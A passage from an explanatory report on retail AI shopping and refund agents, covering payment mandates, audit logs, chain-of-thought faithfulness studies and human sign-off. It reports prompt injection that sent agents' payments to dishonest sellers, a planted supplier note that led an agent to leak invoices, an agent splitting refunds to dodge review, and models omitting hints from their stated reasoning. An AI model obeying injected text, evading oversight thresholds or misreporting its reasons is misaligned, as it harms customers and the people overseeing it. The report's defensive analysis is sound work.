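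In effect, the customer becomes the agent's owner, and the profile is her register entry for it. But her mandate is much less detailed than the one a returns manager would write for a refund agent. The settings Walmart has described cover money and approval, but not which kinds of product or brands the agent may buy. Walmart's examples also don't specify whether the $100 limit applies to each order, each month or the life of the profile. If it applies to each order, an agent could place ten $90 orders without asking her.

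Walmart compared the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card. The comparison works for the separate record and the power to cancel, but less well for judgement, because cardholders normally give the second card to someone they know, who can explain a purchase afterwards.

The Gateway also limits what the agent learns about the customer. In an example from Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves*, a customer asks for her usual milk, and Walmart can identify the brand without sharing her whole shopping history. This protection will weaken with use, because an agent that buys her groceries every week will soon have its own fairly complete record of her purchases.

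Walmart lets an agent inside the Gateway check out alone within the customer's limits, but requires a person to approve every purchase by an agent elsewhere on its site, etailment reports. This gives agents a reason to use the Gateway. Walmart can still ask for extra approval even when a purchase is within the customer's limits, and it can block agents that break its rules.

### Whether the launch took place

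Walmart had promised the profiles within a month, but the first integration arrived slightly late. PYMNTS quotes a Walmart release of 24 November confirming that customers could now shop through Muse. etailment gives the start date as 23 November.

It is less clear how many people can use it. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reported in October that the tools would be open to every account holder, with no paid membership required. But etailment describes the Gateway at launch as an early, invitation-only test version that lacked some functions for some participants. Both could be true if Walmart offers profiles to everyone but admits agents, or shoppers, to the Gateway in stages.

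The October plans included ChatGPT and Gemini as well as Muse. Walmart calls Muse the first of several integrations, so it is not yet clear whether the Gateway works the same way for agents from competing companies.

### Why Amazon keeps outside agents out

Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse in September 2026, after Meta declined its request to leave Amazon's site out of Muse. Shoppers who tried to use the agent there saw a notice that unauthorised agents break Amazon's conditions of use. According to Digiday, Amazon says outside agents should operate openly and respect a retailer's decision not to take part. Amazon also said that Muse was entering customers' accounts without authorisation and might capture their login details. Meta disputes this and says Muse can't see passwords or payment details.

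Amazon does not object to agents in general. It promotes its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, and a feature called Buy for Me, which orders goods from other brands' websites for shoppers in Amazon's app.

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity reached court first. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of using the agent in its Comet browser to make purchases covertly. Comet's users had asked it to shop in their accounts, and Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court suspended her order later that month while it considered the matter. Neither order decided the case, but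 under Chesney's reasoning a customer's consent would not be enough by itself to give an agent access to a shop.

Amazon's security concerns are plausible, particularly for agents that log in as the customer, but it also has advertising to protect. Brands pay for prominent places in search results because people see them, and an agent that reads the results on a shopper's behalf may ignore the adverts. EMARKETER, a market research company, considers Amazon "understandably reluctant to hurt its advertising business". Better login security alone would not settle questions about search results and adverts, which were among the main issues in Amazon's talks with Meta about Muse's return, according to a Fortune report of 25 November cited by Search Engine Journal.

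Walmart has similar revenue at stake but is protecting it by using agents itself. Walmart's *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), a transcript from March, presents agents as a way to put weekly purchases such as detergent "on autopilot", which would also make those customers less likely to shop elsewhere. At the same conference, Walmart executive Daniel Danker said that when another company's agent contacts Sparky, Walmart's assistant, Sparky decides which items to show and in what order. He added that advertisers pay Walmart for sales, and that this model "travels neatly" to places outside Walmart's app.

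Walmart has not said whether Muse's results include paid placements, how many products it sends back or how it ranks them. A brand can't easily find out, except by asking Muse to buy something from the brand's category and seeing which products appear.

### Signed permissions

Limits set in a Walmart profile apply only at Walmart. A customer who sets a $100 limit at each of five shops has authorised up to $500 in total, and none of the shops can see that total. A signed permission is more portable. The customer's device produces a record of what she allowed, and any shop or bank that accepts the format can check it.

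The best-known design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies. Its signed records, called "mandates", each cover only a single purchase or shopping task, unlike the standing mandate a retailer writes for its refund agent.

The signature works much like the one in Web Bot Auth, except that the secret key belongs to the customer and normally stays on her phone. If anybody changes the record after she signs, even by one digit in the price, the check fails. In the first version of the protocol, what she signs depends on whether she is there when the agent buys:

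| | Customer present | Customer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What she signs | A "Cart Mandate": the actual basket and its price | An "Intent Mandate": a description of what she wants, with conditions such as a top price and an expiry time |
| When she signs | After the agent has filled the basket | Before the agent starts looking |
| What the shop can verify | The signature is hers, and the basket is the one the shop offered | The signature is hers, the permission is still in date, and the basket meets the conditions that software can test |
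| What may still go wrong | She approved without reading | The basket meets the conditions but isn't what she meant |

Suppose a customer wants white running shoes in size 6 for no more than £90. If she is present, the agent finds a pair at £84, the shop signs the basket to commit to that offer, and she confirms it on her phone. If she will be asleep when the sale starts at midnight, she signs the description and the £90 limit in advance, and the agent buys when a pair qualifies. A shop that is unsure whether its shoes fit the description can ask her to come back and confirm. A separate "Payment Mandate" shows the card network and her bank that an agent was involved and whether she was present.

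In some disputes, these records would make it much easier to establish what happened. In the earlier case of the customer who wanted one box of candles and received twelve, a signed basket listing twelve would count against her, while a signed instruction for one box would count against whoever sent the rest. Who bears the cost would still depend on the law and the shop's terms.

The signature can't prove that she understood what she signed. An agent may have turned her request into the formal description, and if it wrote "running shoes" where she had said "shoes for a marathon", her signature covers the agent's version. It also can't show that £84 was a good price, that the agent compared other pairs, or that she was the one holding her unlocked phone. Software can check the size and the price, but not whether the shoes are comfortable.

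The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets shops recognise approved agents by their signed requests, and Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a substitute card number tied to that agent. A retailer may have to support several of these schemes, and none of them protects a customer if the shop or bank doesn't check the records.

### What a spending limit misses

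A spending limit caps how much an agent can lose on one order, but it does not affect whether the purchase is any good. An agent with a $100 limit can still buy $95 headphones that break in a week or detergent that the customer already has.

Manipulation is a greater problem, because a seller who wants to attract agents has good reason to stay under the limit. In a test he describes in Search Engine Journal, the website consultant Slobodan Manić had nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shop from the same six shelves. Each shelf contained an obviously fake deal, with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price of a fifth to a quarter of the usual amount. The models bought the fake 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time when it was listed elsewhere.

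Suppose the genuine headphones cost $100, a fake pair costs $20 to $25, and the customer's limit is $50. The agent must ask her before buying the genuine pair, but it can buy the fake pair without asking.

Manić's figures show how much a shop could influence an agent just by changing the order of its list. He did not test Muse or any human shoppers, so the figures can't show that agents are easier to fool than people. In Digiday, Abhishek Bora, head of digital growth at the clothing company All Star Elite, predicts that brands will pay for "sponsored consideration", meaning a place among the products an agent considers. He also asks how an agent would choose a better product from a new brand with no reviews or sales history.

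Microsoft's researchers had found a similar weakness a year earlier in a larger and more controlled setting. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market where language models act as both customers and businesses. In its main experiments, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents, in one market for restaurant meals and another for home improvements. Each customer agent had a list of requirements. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. The researchers scored the results by consumer welfare, the value to customers of what they bought minus what they paid. All the data were artificial, so they knew the best possible purchase in every case.

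The better models came close to the best possible score when the search returned a few well-matched businesses, but did worse when it returned more. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, GPT-5's welfare score fell from about 2,000 to 1,400, and Claude Sonnet 4's from about 1,800 to 600. Most models contacted only a handful of businesses, no matter how many they could see.

The shopping agents also tended to accept the first proposal that arrived. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. In a real market, sellers would respond by spending money on speed rather than on the product.

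In further tests, some business agents tried to manipulate the customers with methods such as invented awards, false claims of popularity, warnings about competitors, and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. Prompt injection led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the dishonest businesses.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Manić's results suggest that the order of options still mattered in late 2026, although he measured position in a list and Microsoft measured the order in which offers arrived. The Microsoft agents also could not check past prices or ask a customer, which probably made them easier to mislead than a well-designed product would be.

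Some of the remedies need only ordinary software. A developer can make an agent collect several offers before choosing, shuffle them, and repeat the choice to see whether it changes. Customers could limit categories, quantities and sellers as well as spending, so that an agent sent for groceries can't buy headphones. A rule that refers suspiciously cheap offers to the customer would have caught Manić's fakes, though it would also interrupt her for some genuine Black Friday deals.

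### How much customers want to delegate

UK regulators found that far more consumers trust AI with comparing prices (66%) than with placing an order (11%), which suggests that most would keep the final decision for themselves. Lewis Silkin, summarising the regulators' report, attributes both figures to a single survey but doesn't give its name, sample size or wording. Small differences in wording couldn't explain a gap of 55 points, but the 11% figure calls for more caution because people may answer differently about toothpaste and about a holiday.

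In another of the report's surveys, 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. The report also found that people worry far more about an unauthorised payment they can't undo than about a bad café recommendation. A generous returns policy may therefore win over more customers than a slightly more accurate agent.

In an August YouGov poll reported by EMARKETER, a higher share of US adults, 42%, said they would be somewhat or very likely to let an agent buy for them if it could guarantee the best possible price. The condition matters because none of the arrangements above offers that guarantee. Walmart promises only that agents see the same prices as people. The same EMARKETER article cites research by the software company Salesforce in which 68% of shoppers worldwide were interested in agents that help with returns and exchanges, where a mistake usually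 costs the customer less.

All of these figures describe what people say they would do. The research company Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had more than 10 million downloads by October, The Straits Times reported, but that figure doesn't measure purchases. Walmart's records could eventually provide better evidence, because separate profiles let the company count how many customers give an agent a spending limit, how many keep approving each order, and how many delete the profile after something goes wrong.

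## Recording what the agent did

Suppose the customer with the cracked coffee machine writes again a month later to say her £140 never arrived. The returns manager can settle the matter only if the retailer's software recorded the refund as it happened. The manager needs to know which agent and version acted, for which customer, under which mandate, on what information, through which tool, with whose approval and with what result.

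### What the record of one refund should hold

For the invented refund agent, the record might look like this:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Which case, and when? | Case 48211, 14 May 2026, 10:42 to 10:58 |
| Which agent and version? | AG-014, with version numbers for its model and instructions |
| For which customer? | Customer 88213, order 5520719 |
| Under which mandate? | Version 3 |
| On what information? | Her message and photograph, the order data the agent retrieved, returns policy version 9 |
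| Through which tool? | "Issue refund": £140 to the original card |
| What did the policy check decide? | Referred to a reviewer, because £140 exceeds £100 |
| With whose approval? | Carol Dent, returns team, 10:57, for £140 on this order |
| With what result? | Payment system accepted the refund at 10:58, reference P-90317 |

The payment reference lets the manager ask the bank where the money went. In practice the software would write several short entries, one each for the call, the referral, the approval and the payment, because nobody should edit an entry once it is written. The shared case number connects these entries.

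The log entry for an approval has to include the amount and the order. If it contained only "approved by Carol Dent", nobody could later tell whether she had agreed to £140 or £14.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish recording that an action happened from recording enough detail to reconstruct it. For example, a log might list every "issue refund" call but leave out the order number, so an auditor couldn't check the £100 cap per order. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field the log never captures, no number of entries is enough to determine whether the agent followed the rule. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that current agent logs omit key fields, which makes it hard to trace an action to its cause.

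The log should also include unsuccessful attempts. If the agent avoids a referral by splitting a £140 refund in two, a log of payments alone would list two ordinary refunds.

### How a hash chain exposes later changes

Someone who wants to hide a bad refund may try to alter the log. A hash function makes this easier to detect. It turns any text into a short fingerprint, which is always the same for the same text and changes completely if one character changes. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

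h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of text end to end. If a thief changes entry 50 from £140 to £40, its content no longer matches h_50. If he recalculates h_50, h_51 is wrong, because the software calculated it from the old value. He would have to recalculate every later hash too.

A thief with full control of the database can rewrite the log and recompute its hashes, since the hash function is public. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate computer, acknowledges that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log's latest hash with a copy kept elsewhere. A retailer could send that hash to internal audit every night and keep it in storage that nobody can overwrite.

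The last entry in a chain is also vulnerable, because no later entry depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. Checking the plain chain revealed edits and deletions at nine positions, but not at the final entry. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 made tampering with the final entry detectable too.

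Bindschaedler and colleagues also publish a fingerprint of each batch on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. That could help two companies that can't agree on whom to trust with the log. The researchers consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for a company's own audits.

Recording each entry takes very little computing time. Their full system took about 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes for a typical entry. Those figures come mostly from tests with synthetic data on one machine. *AuditWeave* (2026), a similar tool, took about 22 microseconds. If the refund agent's 10,000 daily requests produced five entries each, the slower system would add 2.4 seconds of computing and 26 megabytes of data a day, not counting customers' photographs.

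### What an intact chain cannot prove

A chain can only protect what the software wrote. It can't show that an entry was true, or that the software logged every action.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a program that runs a coding agent and records what it does. They then made the program write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

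Logs also lose entries when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, another widely used coding program, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the program rejected the reply and asked for another, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, the logs were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason, but still looked complete.

Dai and colleagues caught these omissions by keeping a second log, outside the program, of the messages passing to and from the model. They compared the two logs to find what the program had left out and what it had added. On one set of runs, for which they had fixed all their rules in advance, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks were all in software, so a retailer shouldn't expect the same rates but can easily use the same method.

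A retailer's payment system already records every refund, so it can serve as the second log. Software can compare the two logs every night. A refund in the agent's log with no matching payment may explain why the customer never received her £140. A payment with no matching entry means that the agent's log is incomplete or that someone else used the agent's account. The second possibility is another reason to give each agent its own account.

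The same approach can test a retailer's public claims. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, wants a company to settle four things before anyone reads the log: the exact policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would decide whether the claim holds and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Suppose a retailer claims that a person approved every refund above £100 in May. A single £140 refund with no approval contradicts the claim, provided the approvals log is complete. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to match every refund above £100 to an approval.

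If the retailer has lost an hour of the approvals log, some refunds may be impossible to judge. Zhao would have the auditor call these refunds undecidable and name the missing log, because reporting a breach would treat the gap as proof that nobody approved them. I think that is right for judging the agent or its reviewers. It would be unfair to hold the gap against a customer, who had no control over the log.

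Zhao's worked example is invented, and nobody has yet tested how accurately auditors reach verdicts this way.

### AgentBound's receipts and the "Five Primitives" ledger

An ordinary log shows that the policy check allowed a refund, but often not which rules it applied. The AgentBound framework therefore creates a signed "governance receipt" for every decision. The receipt contains the proposed action, the versions of the rules in force, the verdict of each of the three authorities and the final outcome. The agent signs first, then the AgentBound service signs the whole receipt, including the agent's signature, so that any later change can be detected.

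An auditor can use the receipt to run the decision again. For the £80 refund to a customer who had changed her address the day before, the auditor fetches the rule versions named in the receipt, applies them to the same action and should again find that a person must review it. This requires the retailer to keep every old version of its rules. A matching result shows only that the service applied those rules correctly, and the address data could still have been wrong.

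Kaul and colleagues print a sample receipt for an agent's proposal to launch an advertising campaign. It records that human approval is required but has no fields for who gave it or when. A retailer would have to add both.

Salfeld-Nebgen's log also keeps the signed evidence behind each decision, so an outsider could check, for example, that the warehouse's system had confirmed a coat's arrival.

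Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a system from their company, Aurite AI, that a few organisations are piloting. The system records every decision to allow or refuse an action in a ledger, links each entry to earlier ones by hash and signs it with the customer's own key, which never leaves a secure key service. The customer can export the records and verify them with a separate program, without using Aurite's systems. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a company in a dispute needs this, because otherwise only the firm that runs the system can say whether it stopped an action.

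They admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the ledger and sign it again. Anyone holding an earlier export could detect the rewrite, but nothing would prevent it. A retailer that wanted to detect such a rewrite would therefore have to export its records regularly, before any dispute began.

Neither AgentBound nor the Aurite ledger comes with measurements of its overhead or delays. Oswal and Cadeddu say that each action waits for a network request, a policy decision and a write to storage, and that signing entries in strict order adds further delay during busy periods. Signing entries slightly later would reduce the delay but leave the newest ones briefly unprotected.

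The closest measurement of the delay from logging is for Aegis, a system Nian and colleagues cite. Aegis checks each tool call against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Together, the two steps added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical call and 23.1 milliseconds to the slowest 1%. A customer wouldn't notice either delay, since the model usually takes at least a second.

Oswal and Cadeddu also report that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed as ready. A retailer can guard against this by regularly putting a broken entry into a copy of the log and confirming that the verifier flags it.

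### Actions, information and stated reasons

A log can record what the agent did, what information it received and what reasons the model gave. An auditor can check actions, such as a refund, against the payment system. The log shows what information the model received, such as the customer's message and photograph, but not which parts affected its decision. The stated reasons might read "the photograph shows a cracked tank, so the damage policy applies". Many models write a long passage of such reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

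Researchers test a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

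*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in which it changed their answer, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The method makes a large difference to these rates. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, which Young attributes partly to more obvious hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall figure to 82.6%.

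In Young's results, models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, doing so only 35.5% of the time. A customer who seeks a refund by writing "your colleague already promised me this" applies similar pressure. A rough keyword search also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a retailer that saves only the agent's replies would lose most of these mentions.

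*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes how much such tests show, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its answer. Its own tests used fairly small models. The models in all of these experiments were answering quiz questions, so none of the percentages is an estimate for an agent handling refunds.

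An auditor can reasonably treat the model's stated reasons as leads to check. If the model wrote that the photograph shows a crack, she can look at the photograph. The "colleague" remark may have affected the refund even if the model gave no sign of it. To test this, she can rerun the case several times with and without the remark and compare the refunds, provided the retailer kept the original information and still has access to the same model version.

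Designers disagree about whether to keep a record of an agent's reasoning. Cheng and colleagues include it in a "decision journal", separate from the log of activities. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private data and some suppliers' contracts may forbid storing it. A sensible compromise is to keep the reasoning for a few weeks to help engineers find faults, and to use the other records to settle disputes.

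### Reading the log

A complete log helps a retailer only if someone reads it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that as agents do more work, checking that work becomes the bottleneck. Their tool links each claim an agent makes to the actions and files that support it, so a reader can go straight to the evidence.

Software can test every entry against fixed rules, but people have to check the agent's judgement, and they can read only a sample. If a share p of actions is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n actions contains at least one faulty one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

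Suppose the refund agent makes 300,000 decisions a month and 0.1% of them, or 300, are faulty. A random sample of 500 has about a 39% chance of including at least one faulty decision, and takes about 17 hours to read at two minutes a record. A sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance and takes 100 hours.

Targeted sampling can do much better for the same effort. The retailer might flag the 5% of cases with warning signs, such as an amount just below £100, a recent change of address or a third claim in a month. What this achieves depends on where the faults are:

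| Sample | Chance of including a faulty decision |
|---|---|
| 500 at random | 39% |
| 3,000 at random | 95% |
| 500 flagged cases, if they hold half of all faults | 99% |
| 500 flagged cases, if faults are no more common among them | 39% |
| 500 flagged cases, if every fault lies elsewhere | 0% |

The last row describes a danger, because people choose warning signs from the faults they already know. A new kind of error, such as misreading one supplier's warranty, might trigger none of them. The signs in this example also all concern refunds that look too generous, so they would miss customers the agent wrongly turned away. The retailer should sample refusals separately and keep part of its reading time for randomly chosen cases.

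Reviewing random cases is also the simplest way to estimate the overall error rate. But if staff read 500 random decisions and find nothing wrong, the true rate could still plausibly be 0.6%, or 60 faulty decisions a day for an agent that makes 10,000.

These figures assume that the reader recognises every fault she sees. If she spots only half of them, her chance of finding at least one falls from 39% to 22% with 500 records, and from 95% to 78% with 3,000. She may also need to compare cases, because each refund in an overnight fraud like the one RH-ISAC imagines can look fine on its own.

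A retailer could have a language model read the log. In tests by Dai and colleagues, three models given the record of a coding task correctly identified the underlying fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overstated the share of their evidence that had independent support by 18 to 55 percentage points. When the researchers had altered a record, one of the more careful models detected the change 49% of the time, and it wrongly flagged 5% of clean records. Human readers, judging by majority, detected 37% of the alterations. A model can help sort cases, but a person should open the entries it cites before acting on its conclusion.

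The format of the log affects how long it takes to find an entry. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for one policy decision and got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. When the log had a separate field for policy decisions, the search returned only the correct entry.

### Privacy limits on the log

An agent's log helps auditors, but it also holds customers' messages, purchases, addresses and photographs of their homes. Some messages mention an illness or a death in the family. UK and EU data protection law requires a company to keep personal data no longer than it needs to, and gives customers the right to get a copy of their data and sometimes to have it deleted. But a customer in England generally has six years to sue over a broken contract, so deleting everything early could leave both sides without evidence.

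The retailer can ease the conflict by keeping some parts of the record longer than others. It might keep photographs and full messages for a year, and the amount, decision, approval and payment reference for six years. It should never copy card numbers into the log, because the payment reference serves the same purpose. Similarly, when an agent attempts an action that nobody has defined, Oswal and Cadeddu's system saves the names of the fields, such as "recipient", but none of the values, because nobody has yet decided which are sensitive.

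Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so *aiAuthZ* keeps the entry and deletes only its sensitive content. The system encrypts that content and calculates the chain from fingerprints of it. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted text and notes this in the log. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that the retailer approved a refund on 14 May, but nobody can read the customer's message.

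Someone who suspects that a deleted message contained a particular phone number can check by calculating that number's fingerprint and comparing it with the leftover one. The retailer can prevent this by mixing a random secret into each fingerprint and deleting the secret along with the message.

Bindschaedler and colleagues give every entry its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives three keys. To delete an entry, the retailer destroys its key and the batch key from which software could recreate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying the keys satisfies the GDPR. Compliance may depend on how long the retailer keeps the remaining data and whether anyone could link it to a person.

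Access to the log needs limits too. The returns manager should be able to open any case her agent handled, but she has no reason to browse a neighbour's purchases, and recording who opens each case would discourage her from doing so. The log also records Carol Dent's name and the time of every approval she gives. A manager could use this to measure how fast she works, so the retailer should tell reviewers whether it will use the log that way.

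### When another company holds part of the record

The retailer's log often covers only part of what happened. The model's supplier may keep its own copy of the exchanges, and a shopping agent's supplier has the conversation in which the customer said what she wanted. With the twelve boxes of candles, the retailer can prove what order it received, but the evidence of what caused the mistake is in someone else's records.

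A supplier's copy can also serve as an independent check. In one set of tests by Dai and colleagues, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched their outside log exactly. The contract should state how long the supplier keeps such copies and whether it will hand them over in a dispute. It should also provide for a shared case number, because matching two companies' logs by time alone is unreliable when several orders arrive in the same second.

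When one company's agent passes work to another's, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the receiving agent's log include the sending agent's identity, the fingerprint of the request in the sending company's log and a signed statement of the authority the sending agent passed on. A retailer whose agent received the work could then show which request it acted on, and the sending company couldn't later substitute a different one. This works only if both companies keep compatible logs.

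*A Black Box for Agentic Processes (2026)* points out that when a company runs its own log, everyone else still has to trust the company, even if the log reveals tampering. Two firms may therefore want to exchange fingerprints of their logs every day, so that neither can rewrite its log unnoticed after a dispute starts.

Reconstructing a missing record afterwards is a poor substitute for keeping one at the time. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that investigators can later identify which agent wrote each passage. When testers removed all the agents' names from the output, the method identified the right agent only about 21% to 24% of the time. The alternatives managed 0% to 4%, but the method is still far too inaccurate to decide who should pay for a wrong order.

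## Human sign-off on high-risk actions

A retailer can use an audit trail to find out which agent accused a customer of fraud, but only after the customer has received the message. Some actions therefore need a person's approval before the agent takes them. Reviews take staff time and make honest customers wait, so the retailer has to choose these actions carefully and check whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

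### A test for high risk

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to a summary in *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*. The rating depends on whether anyone can reverse the tool's effects, what access the tool has and how much money is at stake. The summary gives the example of pausing before a large refund. Rating tools is a reasonable start, but the same refund tool can pay out £14 or £1,400, so a retailer does better to rate each proposed action.

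The risk of an action depends on the size of the possible loss, whether the retailer could reverse it, how many people it affects, what it does to their rights or safety, and how uncertain the facts are. If a retailer simply added up a score for each, four mild answers could hide one severe one. A short series of questions avoids this:

1. Could an error seriously affect anyone's rights or safety? If so, the action needs sign-off.
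2. If not, what could the error cost in total, across everyone affected, after subtracting what the retailer could easily recover? Above a set limit, such as £100, the action needs sign-off.
3. Are the facts in doubt? If so, a lower limit applies, such as £50.

Doubt here should mean something ordinary software can detect, such as a missing delivery scan, rather than the model's own confidence. Five retail actions come out as follows:

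| Action | Loss if wrong | Reversible? | People affected | Rights or safety | Uncertainty | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 refund | £30 | Rarely worth reclaiming | One | Little effect | Usually low | No sign-off; staff read a sample later |
| Closing an account | Future custom, stored credit | Partly | One | Can affect what the customer is owed | High if the reason is suspected fraud | Sign-off, unless the customer asked |
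| Accusing a customer of fraud | The customer, perhaps a legal claim | No | One | Serious | High | Sign-off, and a person sends the message |
| Product recall message | Injuries if it is wrong or late | No | Thousands | Safety | Varies | Sign-off within minutes |
| Price change in 300 stores | Can reach thousands of pounds an hour | The price, but not most sales | Every shopper | Usually little | High if the change is unusually large | Sign-off above a set size |

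The price change shows why the number of people affected matters. If an agent prices a £20 kettle at £2 and each of 300 stores sells two an hour, the retailer loses £10,800 an hour. The loss on each sale is only £18, too small to trigger any sensible limit on a single transaction.

Waiting for approval to send a recall message can itself cause harm. A retailer can reduce that risk by splitting the action. The agent could stop sales of a suspect heater at once, since staff can easily put it back on sale, while a person checks the model numbers and wording before the message goes to customers. Similarly, if an account is suspected of fraud, the agent can refer further refund requests to a reviewer without closing the account.

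### Approval, joint work and supervision

Sign-off is only one way to involve a person. Mondaq reports that Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey described three models at a London conference in September 2026. With a "human in command", the agent prepares the work, such as a contract negotiation in Shah's example, but takes no binding action until a person approves it. With a "human in the loop", the person shares the decision and can redirect the agent as it works. With a "human on the loop", the agent carries out repeatable tasks while a person supervises and steps in when necessary.

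A shop's buyer might approve a supplier contract before the agent sends it. A customer service worker might work alongside an agent on a bereaved customer's late return, rewriting its drafts. A stock manager might only supervise the agent's nightly orders for tinned tomatoes.

Labels for human oversight aren't consistent. IMDA, for example, uses "human-in-the-loop" for approval at set checkpoints, which Shah would call "human in command". A mandate should state what the person does and when, because two managers could read "human in the loop" differently.

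Supervision takes less staff time than approval, but some damage happens before anyone can intervene. If the refund agent handles 1,000 requests in a busy hour at an average of £40, and its supervisor takes ten minutes to notice a fault and stop it, the agent will have paid out about £6,700. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long the supervisor takes to respond and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. It also points out that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy gives it.

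One consultant, Shah, forecast that for the next six to twelve months a person would still approve important decisions by most live agents or share in making them. He expected more repeatable work to move to supervision within two to three years, but said the pace would depend on the risk of the work.

### Target's rule on price matches

Target's agents need human approval to process a price match above a defined threshold, Brad Thompson, a senior vice president of technology at the company, told Shrikanth G in *Target’s Brad Thompson explains the rise of reliable, responsible agentic AI*.

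Thompson also said that control passes to a person when a conversation involves higher risk, breaks one of the agent's guardrails or needs sensitive handling, and he mentioned sensitive returns and possible fraud. The person then takes over the case, rather than approving or rejecting one proposed action as under the price-match rule. That suits suspected fraud, where the agent may have misunderstood the whole conversation.

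This is the company's own account. Thompson did not give the threshold, the number of cases that reach staff or how often staff refuse them. His answers show that Target combines a fixed limit with broader triggers, but outsiders cannot judge from them how well this works.

### One referral from start to finish

Suppose a customer of the invented retailer bought a £180 food mixer with a cracked bowl. Last week the delivery agent sent her a new bowl worth £35. She now writes that the second bowl is cracked too and asks for her money back. The refund agent proposes a £180 refund, and the policy check refers the proposal to Carol Dent in the returns team because it exceeds £100.

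If Carol's screen contains only "Refund £180 for damaged mixer?", she has no reason to think about the bowl. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues study this kind of problem in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report. The tool, the recipient and the file name look fine, so the reviewer can recognise the breach only by connecting the file with an earlier step.

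Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases. Adapted to the mixer, it would contain:

- the returns rule in its original wording, beside the customer's message and photographs;
- the exact action, £180 to the original card for this order, copied from the software's record rather than the agent's description;
- the combined effect: "The retailer has already sent a £35 bowl for this order. This payment would refund the full price, and nobody has asked for the mixer back";
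- links to the records behind that statement, with any gap marked, such as a missing delivery scan for the second bowl.

Carol still has to use her own judgment after reading the statement of the effect. She might sensibly approve the refund on condition that the customer returns the mixer. If she does, the software should treat the changed terms as a new action and run the policy check again.

Meanwhile, the customer receives a message saying that a colleague will decide within two hours. The message must not promise the refund, since the retailer might have to honour it. If Carol hasn't answered after an hour, the case moves to another reviewer, and after two hours it moves to the returns manager. The retailer never pays the refund without a reviewer's approval. For a recall message, the first reviewer might have five minutes, and the case would keep moving up until somebody decided.

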